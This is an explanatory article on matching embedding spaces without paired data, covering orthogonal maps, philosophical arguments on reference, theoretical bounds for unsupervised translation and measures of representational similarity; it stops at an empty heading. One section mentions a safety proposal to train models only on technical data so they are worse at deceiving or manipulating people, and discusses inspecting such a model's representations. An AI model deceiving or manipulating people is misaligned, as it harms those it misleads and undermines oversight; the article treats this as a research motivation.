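# Recovering meaning from structure alone: aligning representations without paired data

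## The task and why models trained on technical data raise it

Unsupervised alignment of representations is the task of matching items in one collection to the corresponding items in another without any example pairs. The collections are usually sets of vectors from machine-learning models, such as the word vectors of an English model and those of a Spanish one, or the vectors that two image models compute for photographs. The only information available is the pattern of similarities within each set. "Alignment" here means a matching or a map between two sets of vectors. It does not refer to whether an AI system shares human aims.

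Much of the work comes from machine translation, where raw text is easier to get than bilingual dictionaries. An odder version of the same problem arises in AI safety. Suppose a model is trained only on mathematics, code, physics and chemistry, with text about people left out. Could someone still work out which of its representations correspond to which human concepts, and could the model work this out itself?

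### Embeddings and the company words keep

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent an item such as a word, a text or an image. All the vectors a model can produce, and the distances between them, make up its embedding space. The simplest way to get vectors for words is to count the words that appear near them. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give counts from Wikipedia of how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* appear near a given word. The vector for *cherry* is (442, 8, 2), the vector for *digital* is (5, 1683, 1670) and the vector for *information* is (5, 3982, 3325).

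The usual way to compare two such vectors, v and w, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v · w is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |v| is the length of v. The value ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones, and is 0 for vectors at right angles. Common words have longer vectors because they occur more often near other words, and dividing by the lengths corrects for this. The value is 0.996 for *information* and *digital* and 0.018 for *information* and *cherry*.

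Later methods learn the vectors instead of counting. The best known, word2vec, starts by giving each word a random vector, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. It then works through a large body of text, adjusting each word's vector to be more like those of nearby words and less like those of words drawn at random. The information is in the positions of the vectors relative to each other, and no single number in a vector has a clear interpretation.

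The standard explanation for why that position relates to meaning is the distributional hypothesis, that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) puts this in terms of vectors, saying that words with similar rows in a table of words against contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris made the classic argument for the hypothesis in *Distributional Structure* (1954), where he compared *oculist* with *eye-doctor* and with *lawyer*. *Eye-doctor* fits in almost any sentence where *oculist* does, but *lawyer* would rarely appear in many of those sentences, such as ones about eye examinations. Harris proposed that how much words differ in meaning corresponds roughly to how much their surroundings differ.

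Harris's claim was fairly modest. He thought a linguist could use words' surroundings to measure how far two words diverge and say something about how their meanings differ, but not to define a word's meaning fully. The founders of this tradition also disagreed about what counts as a surrounding. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette reread Harris alongside the British linguist J. R. Firth and found two divergent theories. Harris's is confined to linguistic form, which is all that alignment from structure alone can use, while Firth's also includes the wider context in which people speak.

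### Same relations, different coordinates

Two models can match on all of these relations but share no coordinates. Here are three words in an invented two-dimensional English space, with their translations in an invented Spanish one.

| English word | Vector | Spanish word | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | perro | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | gato | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| bread | (0, 1) | pan | (−1, 0) |

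The Spanish space is the English one rotated by ninety degrees, so the cosines between words are the same in both: 0.8 for dog and cat, 0.6 for cat and bread, and 0 for dog and bread. But the rotation gives each English word a cosine of 0 with its own translation, and it makes the vector for *perro* identical to the vector for *bread*. Matching words by their coordinates would therefore translate *bread* as "dog". Matching them by their similarities within each space gets all three words right without a dictionary. *Cat* matches *gato* because each belongs to both the 0.8 pair and the 0.6 pair in its language. *Dog* then matches *perro*, the other word in the 0.8 pair, and *bread* matches *pan*, the other word in the 0.6 pair.

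Real embedding spaces from separate training runs routinely have different orientations, because training starts from random numbers and doesn't favour any particular orientation. *Word Embeddings* (2020) notes that the cosine between a word's vector from one run and the same word's vector from another is therefore meaningless, even when the cosines between words within one run match those within the other.

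The best-known picture of two languages sharing a shape comes from *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013). It shows the English words *one* to *five* beside the Spanish *uno* to *cinco*, projected into two dimensions, and the two arrangements look strikingly alike. According to the caption, the researchers rotated the plots by hand to bring out the resemblance. They already knew which words were translations, so the picture is decent evidence that the shapes agree, but no evidence that a machine could find the rotation unaided.

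### Matching, translating, interpreting

People use "alignment" for several tasks. Kalinowski and An (2020), in *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs*, define embedding alignment as matching the embeddings of one set to those of another, and under the same heading they discuss linear maps that also apply to words outside the original vocabulary. These tasks need separating because success at one can look like success at another.

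Matching takes two finished sets of items and returns a pairing. The input can be just two tables of similarities between items, one per set, with no coordinates. Success is the share of items paired correctly, scored against a key that the solver never saw. Two sets of ten items allow 3,628,800 one-to-one pairings. A random one-to-one pairing gets one item right on average, regardless of the size of the sets, so two or three correct pairs in a thousand mean very little.

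Translating concerns an item that was in neither set, so the solver needs a rule that applies to any vector, not just a list of pairs. Suppose the invented English model now places *milk* at (0.28, 0.96). The quarter turn carries it to (−0.96, 0.28), and the translation succeeds if *leche* is the nearest Spanish word to that point. Mikolov and colleagues scored their method by how often the right word was the nearest to the landing point (precision at 1) or among the five nearest (precision at 5). With word vectors trained on billions of words of news, they got 53% and 75% from English to Spanish. The figure of almost 90% precision at 5 in their abstract applies when the method skips the words with the least confident translations and translates only about half of the test set. The scoring is strict because it counts a correct synonym as a mistake.

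Interpreting means saying what an item is about. The input is a vector, its relations to other vectors, and whatever the interpreter already knows. The output is a statement in human terms, which succeeds if it is true. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of *ongchoi*, a word most English readers don't know. Ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, it is superb over rice, and its leaves go with salty sauces. The same is true of spinach and chard, so readers correctly conclude that ongchoi is a leafy green (it is water spinach). They can do this because the relations place the word near spinach and chard, and they already know what those are.

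Alignment alone doesn't reveal meaning either. Someone could correctly pair every word in two languages that nobody can read and still not know what any of the words mean. Matching and translating lead to an interpretation only when somebody already understands one side and can use the mapping to label the other.

### Anchors and the orthogonal map

Finding the map is easy with enough paired data, meaning items known to correspond across the two spaces, such as a word and its translation or a sentence that two models have both embedded. Unpaired data are two separate collections, such as a year of English newspapers and a year of Spanish ones, with no record of which items correspond. An anchor is a single corresponding pair, known or assumed, that a method uses to determine the rest of the match. Kalinowski and An classify methods partly by how much paired data they need. Some need none,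 as in unsupervised word translation.

Mikolov and colleagues relied heavily on paired data. They ran the 5,000 most frequent source words through Google Translate, used the resulting word pairs as anchors, and tested on the next 1,000 words. Writing x for a source word's vector and z for the vector of its translation, they looked for the matrix W that minimises the sum of |Wx − z|² over all the anchors. In two dimensions, W has four entries and each anchor supplies two equations, so two anchors determine W. This is why they could say that, in their two-dimensional plot, knowing the translations of *one* and *four* would be enough to translate the other numbers.

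Digits, names and shared spellings can also act as anchors between two languages, even when nobody calls them that. Mikolov and colleagues discarded every word containing a capital letter, to keep names from inflating their results, and replaced all numerals with a single token. Someone judging a claim of alignment "without paired data" should check for the same precautions. Assumed anchors may also be wrong. *UWB @ DIACR-Ita* (2020), an entry in a competition to detect words whose meaning had changed over time, used every word common to the two vocabularies as an anchor, presumably including some whose meaning had changed. The method can tolerate that if most of the anchors are sound.

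That entry also required W to be orthogonal, which is the usual first choice. An orthogonal map is a rotation or a reflection, so WᵀW = I, the identity matrix. It preserves every length, distance and angle, and hence every cosine. If two spaces differ only in how training happened to orient them, an orthogonal map relates them exactly. It also has less freedom to fit noise. Between two spaces of 300 dimensions, a general linear map has 90,000 adjustable numbers, while an orthogonal one has 44,850 and cannot improve its score by moving hard-to-match words closer together.

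The true relation need not be orthogonal, though. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that methods such as word2vec learn two matrices, one for words and one for contexts, and that the training objective depends only on their product. Multiplying the word matrix by any invertible matrix C and the context matrix by the inverse of C leaves that product unchanged. Stretching or shearing the word vectors therefore doesn't affect the training objective if the context vectors are adjusted to match, but it can change the cosine similarities between words. In the invented English space, doubling the second coordinate of every word lowers the cosine of *cat* with *dog* from 0.80 to 0.55 and raises its cosine with *bread* from 0.60 to 0.83, which changes *cat*'s nearest neighbour.

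So two models could fit the same text equally well and disagree about which words are similar. How much real pairs of models disagree has to be measured. Mikolov and colleagues did not require the map to be orthogonal, and they got their best English-to-Spanish results on a smaller set of texts by mapping 800 dimensions down to 200, which no rotation can do. An orthogonal map is a sensible first guess, but it should be dropped when the data contradict it.

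### A model without people in it

Some safety researchers have proposed training powerful AI systems only on science, engineering and mathematics. They hope that a system with no model of humans would be much worse at deceiving or manipulating them. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives this as one of several reasons to avoid human models. A system trained this way, which we will call a technical model, would have embeddings like any other model, and we can ask two questions about them.

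The outsider asks whether a person could map the technical model's representations onto human concepts. This person has the technical model's vectors and a second space whose items carry human labels, such as the embeddings of a model trained on ordinary text. The person starts by matching the two spaces and translating between them. Once the technical model's representations have labels, the person can interpret them. Someone can then check the labels, for instance by giving the technical model new inputs and seeing whether a representation becomes active when its label implies it should.

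The question is whether a model trained on technical data could connect its representations with human beings by itself. It has one representation space and no labelled set to compare it with. Success would show in what the model can do, such as infer that creatures like us exist or predict how one of them would act, rather than in a list of pairs.

Answering one question doesn't settle the other. The outsider may succeed only because of the labelled space, which the model lacks. Conversely, a model might infer a good deal about programmers from the habits visible in their code even if nobody could map its vectors. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even highly abstract tasks such as puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them. For safety, a map would help the outsider inspect the system, but a model that made the connection itself would defeat the purpose of leaving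 people out of its training.

Harris made a similar distinction in 1954. He thought that distributional structure exists in a language as much as any scientific structure exists in the data it describes. Whether speakers also have this structure was, for him, a separate question of fact, which analysing the language does not directly investigate. The parallel is loose, but finding structure in a model's vectors likewise does not show what the model can do with that structure.

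The line moves if a technical model is also given a large body of ordinary text, unlabelled and unpaired. The model then has material from both sides, much as the outsider does.

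## Whether structure alone can determine what corresponds to what

To label a technical model's representations, an outsider first has to match two spaces. If the similarities fit two different matchings equally well, more computation can't determine which one is right. A case with four items on each side is small enough to check by hand.

### Four items, twenty-four matchings

Space A contains the items a, b, c and d, and space B contains w, x, y and z. In the table, "ab" is the similarity between a and b, and so on.

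| Pair in A | Similarity | Pair in B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.90 | yw | 0.85 |
| ac | 0.50 | yz | 0.45 |
| ad | 0.20 | yx | 0.25 |
| bc | 0.60 | wz | 0.65 |
| bd | 0.30 | wx | 0.30 |
| cd | 0.10 | zx | 0.10 |

For each of the six pairs of items in A, we square the difference between the two items' similarity and that of their partners in B. The matching's error is the sum of these squares. Finding the matching with the lowest error is a quadratic assignment problem, which gets hard quickly as the sets grow, but four items allow only 24 matchings.

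The rows of the table line up under the matching a–y, b–w, c–z, d–x. Four rows differ by 0.05 and two agree exactly, so the squared differences sum to 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01. The next-best matching swaps the partners of a and b, and its sum is 0.06. Two more matchings also match ab to yw but swap the partners of c and d, and their sums exceed 0.3. The other 20 match ab to a different pair, which alone adds at least (0.90 − 0.65)² = 0.0625.

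One matching is therefore clearly the best. It is the true matching only if true counterparts have nearly the same similarities, and we can't confirm that from the numbers.

If ac and bc in space A are instead both 0.55, and ad and bd are both 0.25, the two leading matchings each have a cost of 0.025, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. This happens because a and b have become interchangeable. A symmetry, or automorphism, of a space is a rearrangement of its items that leaves every similarity unchanged, and swapping a with b is now a symmetry of A. Swapping the partners of a and b in any matching therefore leaves its cost unchanged, whatever the similarities in B. The tie remains in this example even though y and w still differ in their similarities to z and x.

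Exact ties are unlikely in measured data, but near-ties cause trouble too. The gap between the costs of the two leading matchings is

2[(bc − ac)(wz − yz) + (bd − ad)(wx − yx)]

Each product is a difference between a and b times the corresponding difference between y and w. With the original numbers, the gap is 0.05. The gap would shrink to 0.01 if ac and bc were 0.54 and 0.56, and ad and bd were 0.24 and 0.26. Measuring ac as 0.57 instead of 0.54 would then make the wrong matching appear to fit better than the right one.

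A fifth item could break the tie if it were closer to a than to b and its counterpart were closer to y than to w. A single anchor pairing a with y could also break it. But some symmetries remain no matter how many items are added. Replacing every complex number with its conjugate, which swaps i and −i, preserves all sums and products, so no algebraic relation to the real numbers distinguishes i from −i. A model trained on mathematics papers could probably still separate them, because people write i much more often than −i.

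### Newman's objection

Some philosophers have worried that structure determines almost nothing. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would be trivial.

Newman began by defining two collections, each with its own relation, as having the same structure if their members can be paired one-to-one so that two members are related exactly when their partners are. One of his examples is a group of people and a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances. Four people who each know exactly two of the others form a ring. The ring has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), so eight of the 24 possible matchings between people and dots correctly preserve who knows whom.

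He then argues that if we know only the structure of the world, we know only that its objects stand in some relation with structure W. But a relation, as Russell defined it, can be any set of pairs, however arbitrary, so we can define a relation with structure W on any collection with the right number of members. For example, a teaspoon, the Moon, Lisbon and the number 7 form the acquaintance ring if we define the relation by these pairs: teaspoon and Moon, Moon and Lisbon, Lisbon and 7, 7 and teaspoon. Therefore, if we know only the structure of the world, we know only how many things are in it.

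This would rule out unsupervised alignment if the relations were unknown, but they are known. Newman exempted structure that comes from "a given, definite, relation", and cosine similarity is such a relation. It is fixed beforehand, so nobody can choose it to make two tables agree. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell along similar lines. On the first, we know only that some relations or other exist, which amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the second, we know a particular structure, which is far from trivial but leaves out the identity of the objects. A table of similarities between unlabelled items is much closer to the second reading.

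Newman's point does apply when the map can be chosen freely after seeing the data. A general linear map can send any 300 linearly independent vectors in a 300-dimensional space exactly onto any 300 target vectors, in any order, so a perfect fit to 300 pairs is no evidence that the pairs are right. An orthogonal map, however, can fit perfectly only if the vectors in the two sets already have the same lengths and the same angles between them.

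### Putnam's cherries and Quine's rabbit

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument shows that a complete list of true sentences leaves open what any of the words refer to. Putnam takes any one-to-one rearrangement π of all the objects in the world. He reinterprets every name to refer to π of its old referent, and every predicate and relation to hold of the rearranged objects. "Felix is a cat" was true because Felix was among the cats, and it is still true because π(Felix) is among the objects that π assigns to the cats, even if those objects are cherries. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value.

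Putnam meant this result as a reductio of metaphysical realism (PhilPapers, *The model theoretic argument*). He did not accept that reference is this indeterminate. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, describes the view Putnam was attacking as the idea that even an ideal theory, verified as far as possible, might be false. Lewis also credits Newman with anticipating the argument.

Unlike the swap of a and b, Putnam's permutation moves the relations along with the objects, so it works in every world, symmetrical or not. Someone matching two tables of similarities has to leave both tables as they are, and can reshuffle items without changing the similarities only where there is a symmetry. The permutation argument therefore concerns interpretation and doesn't make matching ambiguous.

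W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers of a language are disposed to say and still disagree with each other. In his example, a linguist is working on an unknown language with no interpreter or dictionary. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit equally well, since one is present whenever the others are. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the local word for "same", and a different translation of that word can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai".

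Haukioja (2017) lists Quine's argument and Putnam's among three central arguments about indeterminate reference in analytic philosophy. The two have different implications for alignment. Quine's linguist sees a rabbit and hears a word at the same time, which is a form of paired data. If Quine is right, the indeterminacy he describes also affects ordinary bilingual dictionaries, so it gives no special reason to distrust a match found without pairs. In practice, nearly everyone would be satisfied with an alignment that reproduced a good dictionary.

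### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply the worry to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

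The octopus handles small talk well, but eventually the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, and Bender and Koller say it could not give useful help. It may have noticed that certain words turn up in similar contexts, but it couldn't pick out the object a word refers to from a row of objects. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and they conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn it. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) reaches a similar view of the distributional hypothesis. It argues that patterns of language use reflect aspects of the world, but that being able to represent these patterns does not mean being able to extract meaning from them.

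The bear example is the weak part of the thought experiment because it assumes that the system couldn't give good advice, when a system that had read enough about sticks, string and angry animals might well do so. The row of objects is a better test. Someone who knows every relation between words, but has never connected any of them to anything other than words, has no basis for choosing which object a word refers to.

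### Natural relations, conceptual roles and borrowed meaning

Lewis replied to Putnam that some referents are better than others. Most of the classes one could define are gerrymandered, and only an elite few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis treated naturalness as a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, and both are more natural than the class of green things. The right interpretation of a language best balances making its theory true with giving its words natural referents, so it may include some less natural referents where there is good reason.

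Putnam's objection to proposals like this was that any constraint on reference is just more theory, and a permutation can reinterpret the words in it like any others. Lewis replied that interpretations have to conform to the constraint itself, whether or not the theory states it.

Alignment methods can similarly restrict the maps they consider, by allowing only rotations or by penalizing complicated maps. This rules out most of the arbitrary matches that Newman's argument would allow, without adding any data. But the restriction has to suit the spaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* reports an objection from William Demopoulos that theories can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. Likewise, two real embedding spaces may correspond through a map that isn't simple. Work on natural latents tries to prove that different learners will settle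 on some of the same concepts, which would give this kind of restriction a better foundation.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill respond to the octopus argument in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how its representation relates to other representations, and that many meaningful words don't refer to anything one could point to. If so, a model's meanings would be found in how its internal states relate to one another, and the octopus would have a good deal of meaning.

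Symmetry is a problem for the strongest version of this view, which holds that a word's meaning is nothing more than its role. If that were true, two words with exactly the same role would have to mean the same thing. "Left" and "right" have very similar roles, and swapping them throughout a large body of text would leave most of it just as sensible, though they mean different things. The view is more plausible for words that have many asymmetric relations to other words.

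The most useful reply for alignment is more modest. Matching to a space that already has meaning requires much less than creating meaning. Lewis thought descriptions work well for adding new words to a language whose other words already refer. A detective who says that Jack the Ripper is whoever committed certain murders gives the name a referent, provided someone fits the description. The detective could also introduce Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher together by describing what each did and how they are related, and both names would gain referents if a suitable pair existed. Paradox arises only when someone tries to introduce the entire vocabulary this way, with no older words to rely on.

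The octopus has to work out the meaning of the entire vocabulary, whereas an outsider with a labelled space is in the detective's position and can take meanings from the labels. The outsider still has to determine whether one candidate fits better than all the others. Lewis accepted that two might fit equally well, in which case the name refers to both indeterminately, much as a could correspond to either y or w.

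### A ground truth and a prior

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) work out mathematically how much structure is needed to distinguish the right candidate from the others, for two simplified kinds of language. They are interested in sperm whales, for which there are no paired whale and English sentences. Whales also have no reason to talk about some of the things people discuss, such as smartphones.

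They start by stipulating a correct answer. Imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and the whales' language. Her translation of each whale text x is the ground truth, f⋆(x). Where English has no words for something, she might produce "(something about echolocation)". A candidate translator f_θ, where θ stands for its settings, has an error rate equal to the probability that its output differs from hers:

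err(θ) = Pr[f_θ(x) ≠ f⋆(x)]

Quine would object to the mermaid because he denied that there is a single correct translation manual. If there is one, the mermaid makes the error rate well defined, even though nobody can measure it.

To guide the translator, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a prior, ρ(y), which measures how plausible the English text y is as a translation. The prior replaces a common assumption in unsupervised translation, that correct translations from the source language would look statistically like ordinary text in the target language. A language model could supply this prior. GPT-3 gave "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". After the opening "A sperm whale said:", it gave the squid sentence more than 5,000 times the probability of the cheeseburger sentence.

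The method then chooses the translator whose outputs are most plausible taken together, by minimising the sum of log(1/ρ(f_θ(x))) over the recorded texts. Judging many texts together exposes mistakes that would go unnoticed in a single sentence. In one example, one translator correctly writes that the speaker is back from the reef, and another wrongly writes "ocean basin". GPT-3 assigned about the same probability to both opening paragraphs. The next paragraph mentions sea turtles at the same place, so a translator that consistently repeats the mistake says that turtles live in the deep ocean. The probability of its whole text is about 10⁻²⁵, compared with 10⁻²² for the correct one.

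### How many relations are enough

The first of the two simplified languages is a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is a concept and each link is a fact that a sentence can express. A small example uses Welsh and English sentences about which animals eat which. The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans). The Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*.

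*Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* means "shark". This match breaks the symmetry between the animals. *Eog* is the other animal that *siarc* eats, so it means "salmon", and *bennog*, which salmon eat, means "herring". Word order differs between the two languages, but consistently.

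The general model generates both graphs at random. With a probability of at least 99%, the most plausible translator has an error rate of at most

O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α)√(r log n / m) )

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of concepts in the target language.
- r is the number of concepts in the source language, all of which have a counterpart among the n.
- d is the average degree, the number of links per concept, and serves as a rough measure of how complex the language is.
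- α is the agreement between the graphs. For each possible link, they are certain to agree with probability α, and otherwise chance decides each graph's link independently.
- m is the number of source sentences available.
- O(…) means "up to a constant factor", so the formula shows how the bound on the error scales and doesn't predict an error rate.

The term containing m comes from the limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The term log n/(α²d) doesn't contain m, so more data doesn't remove it. Even with every sentence of the source language, parts of its graph may fit the target graph in more than one way, and two similar triangles of concepts are enough to cause this ambiguity.

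A counting argument roughly explains where that term comes from. There are at most nʳ ways to assign the source concepts to target concepts, so specifying one takes about r log n bits. If p is the chance that any two concepts are linked, the source graph contains about pr² facts. Multiplying the number of facts by α² to account for disagreement, then dividing the bits by the result, gives log n/(α²pr). The full theorem has this form, with pr where the simplified statement has d. The values of pr and d are close when the languages are of similar size. For a small source language, pr is the safer reading because it counts only links among the source language's own concepts. If whales had 50 concepts, the thousands of links among English concepts outside those 50 would not increase pr.

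The guarantee depends on the square of the agreement α, so halving α requires four times as many links per concept, d, to keep the permanent term the same. For example, α²d is 32 when α = 0.8 and d = 50, but when α = 0.4, d must be 200 to give the same value. Halving α also requires four times as many sentences to keep the sampling term the same. These requirements come from the guarantee, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove no lower bound for this model, so a better proof might show that fewer links are enough.

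The result suggests that matching a technical model's concepts to human ones depends on how densely the model's concepts connect to one another and how many of those connections also hold among the human concepts. Many thinly connected concepts would be hard to match, and collecting more vectors for the same concepts wouldn't fix that.

### Nonsense as evidence

The other simplified language has no internal structure, so its texts could be arbitrary strings. The two languages have in common only what counts as nonsense. Each possible text has a probability α of being something nobody would say in either language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". (This α is unrelated to the agreement between graphs.) A translator that turns something a whale really said into nonsense must be wrong.

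The resulting bound on the error rate, again with at least 99% probability, is

O( log|Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)) )

Here |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, |T| is the number of texts in the source language before removing the nonsense, and m is again the number of source texts available. The formula follows from eliminating translators that produce nonsense. A translator that is wrong on a fraction ε of texts produces nonsense on roughly αε of them, so the probability that it survives m samples is about (1 − αε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−αεm). All candidates with error rate ε are likely to be eliminated once e^(−αεm) is small compared with 1/|Θ|, so the survivors' error rate is around log|Θ|/(αm). The formula uses the smaller of m and |T| in place of m because more data stops reducing the error once the language has no new texts.

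The base-2 logarithm of |Θ| is the number of bits needed to specify a translator. A translator that replaces each of 10,000 words with another needs about 118,000 bits. If any one-to-one function from texts to texts counts as a translator, log|Θ| grows so large that the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Newman's argument leads to the same conclusion, that structure can't determine the right map when every possible map is a candidate.

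Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for this model. Some families of translators contain ambiguities that no algorithm could resolve better by more than a constant factor. They also compare both models with ordinary supervised translation and find that the error depends on the number of examples in much the same way, which they take as a sign that unsupervised translation may not need much more data. In practice so far, as they acknowledge, supervised systems have outperformed unsupervised ones that had several orders of magnitude more training data.

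### What the simulations can and can't support

Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on artificial languages. For the knowledge graphs, they used ten target concepts, linked each pair with probability 0.5, and tried every possible translator. With nine source concepts, the error fell as the agreement rose from 0 to 0.33, 0.66 and 1. With agreement fixed at 0.5, larger source languages were easier to translate (they tested 1, 4, 7 and 10 concepts). They ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

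The test of the nonsense model used 100,000 source texts, a million target texts and 100,000 random translators, one of which was correct. The average error of the surviving translators fell as the sample grew to 100 texts, and fell further when more of the possible texts were nonsense.

These results support little more than the direction of the effects. The simulated languages come from the same random processes that the theorems assume. The proven bound is also uninformative at this scale, because an error rate can't be higher than 1 and the bound's permanent term alone comes to about 171 with nine source and ten target concepts, nearly complete agreement and a 1% chance of failure. With the constants in the proof, two languages of equal size in which half of all pairs are linked would need about 56,000 concepts before that term fell below 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim tight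 bounds and describe the work as a first step.

Both models are stylized, and neither is meant to capture natural language accurately. They assume that translation is one-to-one, so the target language can express everything that the source language can, and that the correct translator is always among the candidates. They also assume that every text that occurs is equally common, which makes the problem harder in one respect because it removes clues from word frequency. The theorems ignore computing time. Trying every assignment is feasible with ten concepts on each side, but 20 on each side allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments.

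The most questionable assumption is probably randomness. Large random graphs with a reasonable number of links almost never have symmetries, and independent disagreements tend to cancel out, but real languages could have confusions that follow a pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for this with "plausible ambiguities", which are wrong translators whose outputs the prior rarely rules out, such as one that swaps "left" and "right". They say that some of these ambiguities can only be resolved with supervision, meaning translations known to be correct. They also describe two beings who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

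### Later work

Later experiments fit the theory only loosely. *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation* (2024) studied back-translation, a common method in which two translators train on each other's output. Shared syntax and very simple semantic structure were not enough for good translations. This is roughly what the knowledge-graph bound predicts when concepts have few links, although the training method may also have missed information in the data.

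*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) comes closer to the whale problem. It used no parallel text to translate messages that artificial agents had developed among themselves into English. The best score was 9.21 on BLEU, a scale up to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. That is well above the baseline but modest compared with supervised translation between human languages. The agents with the most varied messages got the worst score, 6.08, so it oversimplifies the theory to say that complex languages are easier to translate. The theory's bound improves with the links that the two languages share, and variety by itself may only make translation harder.

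Related theory studies identifiability, or whether two models that explain the data equally well must agree about the underlying concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives two general theorems for proving identifiability. It leaves as an open problem the case where none of the models considered produces the true data. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the equivalent case by assuming that the correct translator is always among the candidates. A technical model, for example, may have no representation that corresponds to jealousy, in which case no one-to-one matching with a complete set of human concepts is correct. A solver would still return the best-scoring matching, which would pair jealousy with a representation of something else. Experiments on domain mismatch have tested milder versions of this problem.

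## Measuring how much structure two models share

The guarantee from Goldwasser and colleagues depends on α, the agreement between two networks of concepts. They could choose α in their simulations, but for two real models it has to be measured. Different measures can produce very different results for the same two models. Much of the argument in 2026 over whether AI models are converging on a shared picture of the world is about which measure to trust.

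### Three measures

Suppose two models have each embedded the same n items. For each model, we can make a table, called a kernel, of the dot products between every pair of vectors, Kᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's vector for item i. If every vector has length 1, the entries are cosine similarities.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables as wholes. It first centres each table, which amounts to shifting the vectors so that their average is zero. It then treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

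CKA(K, L) = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

The bars mark the centred tables. CKA is 1 if the centred tables are identical apart from an overall scale, and it ignores any rotation of either space. Large entries dominate the sums, so CKA mostly reflects the few directions along which the items vary most. It can miss differences between the models in which of several close items is closest.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at those close items. For each item, we list its k nearest neighbours in each model and work out what share of them appears on both lists. The score is the average of these shares:

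s = (1/n) Σ |Nₖ(i) ∩ Mₖ(i)| / k

Here Nₖ(i) and Mₖ(i) are the sets of item i's neighbours in the two models. The score doesn't depend on the neighbours' distances, their order, or anything about items outside the list. If the models are unrelated, each neighbour in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1), or about k/n, of also being a neighbour in the other. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, chance level is about 0.0098.

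CKA and the neighbour score can give quite different results. Stretching the invented English space changed *cat*'s nearest neighbour. CKA between the old and new tables of cosines is still 0.93, but the neighbour score with k = 1 is only 0.67, where chance for three items is 0.5.

Laplacian eigenvalue similarity compares the shapes of two spaces. We turn each space into a graph by linking every item to its nearest neighbours. The graph's Laplacian is a matrix with each item's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. We sort the eigenvalues of each Laplacian and add up the squared differences between the largest corresponding ones. A smaller total means the graphs are more similar. Researchers have used this total to predict how well translation between two languages will work.

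For the ring of four acquaintances from Newman's argument, the Laplacian eigenvalues are 4, 2, 2 and 0. For four people in a chain, they are about 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0, so the squared differences between the two lists add up to 2.34. Two rings of four have a difference of 0, but eight matchings between them fit equally well, and the eigenvalues don't show which person corresponds to which. A difference of 0 also doesn't prove that two graphs have the same shape, because some graphs with different shapes have the same eigenvalues.

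CKA and the neighbour score both need paired items. Row i of one table has to describe the same thing as row i of the other, so someone with two unlabelled spaces can't compute either. One could search all pairings for the highest CKA, but that is a quadratic assignment problem, and the resulting score would not be independent evidence, because the search maximised it. Eigenvalue similarity needs no pairs, but it gives a single number and no pairing. All three measures are therefore most useful for diagnosis. For example, someone could compute them on models with known pairs to judge whether a search without pairs is likely to work on similar models.

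### The Platonic representation hypothesis

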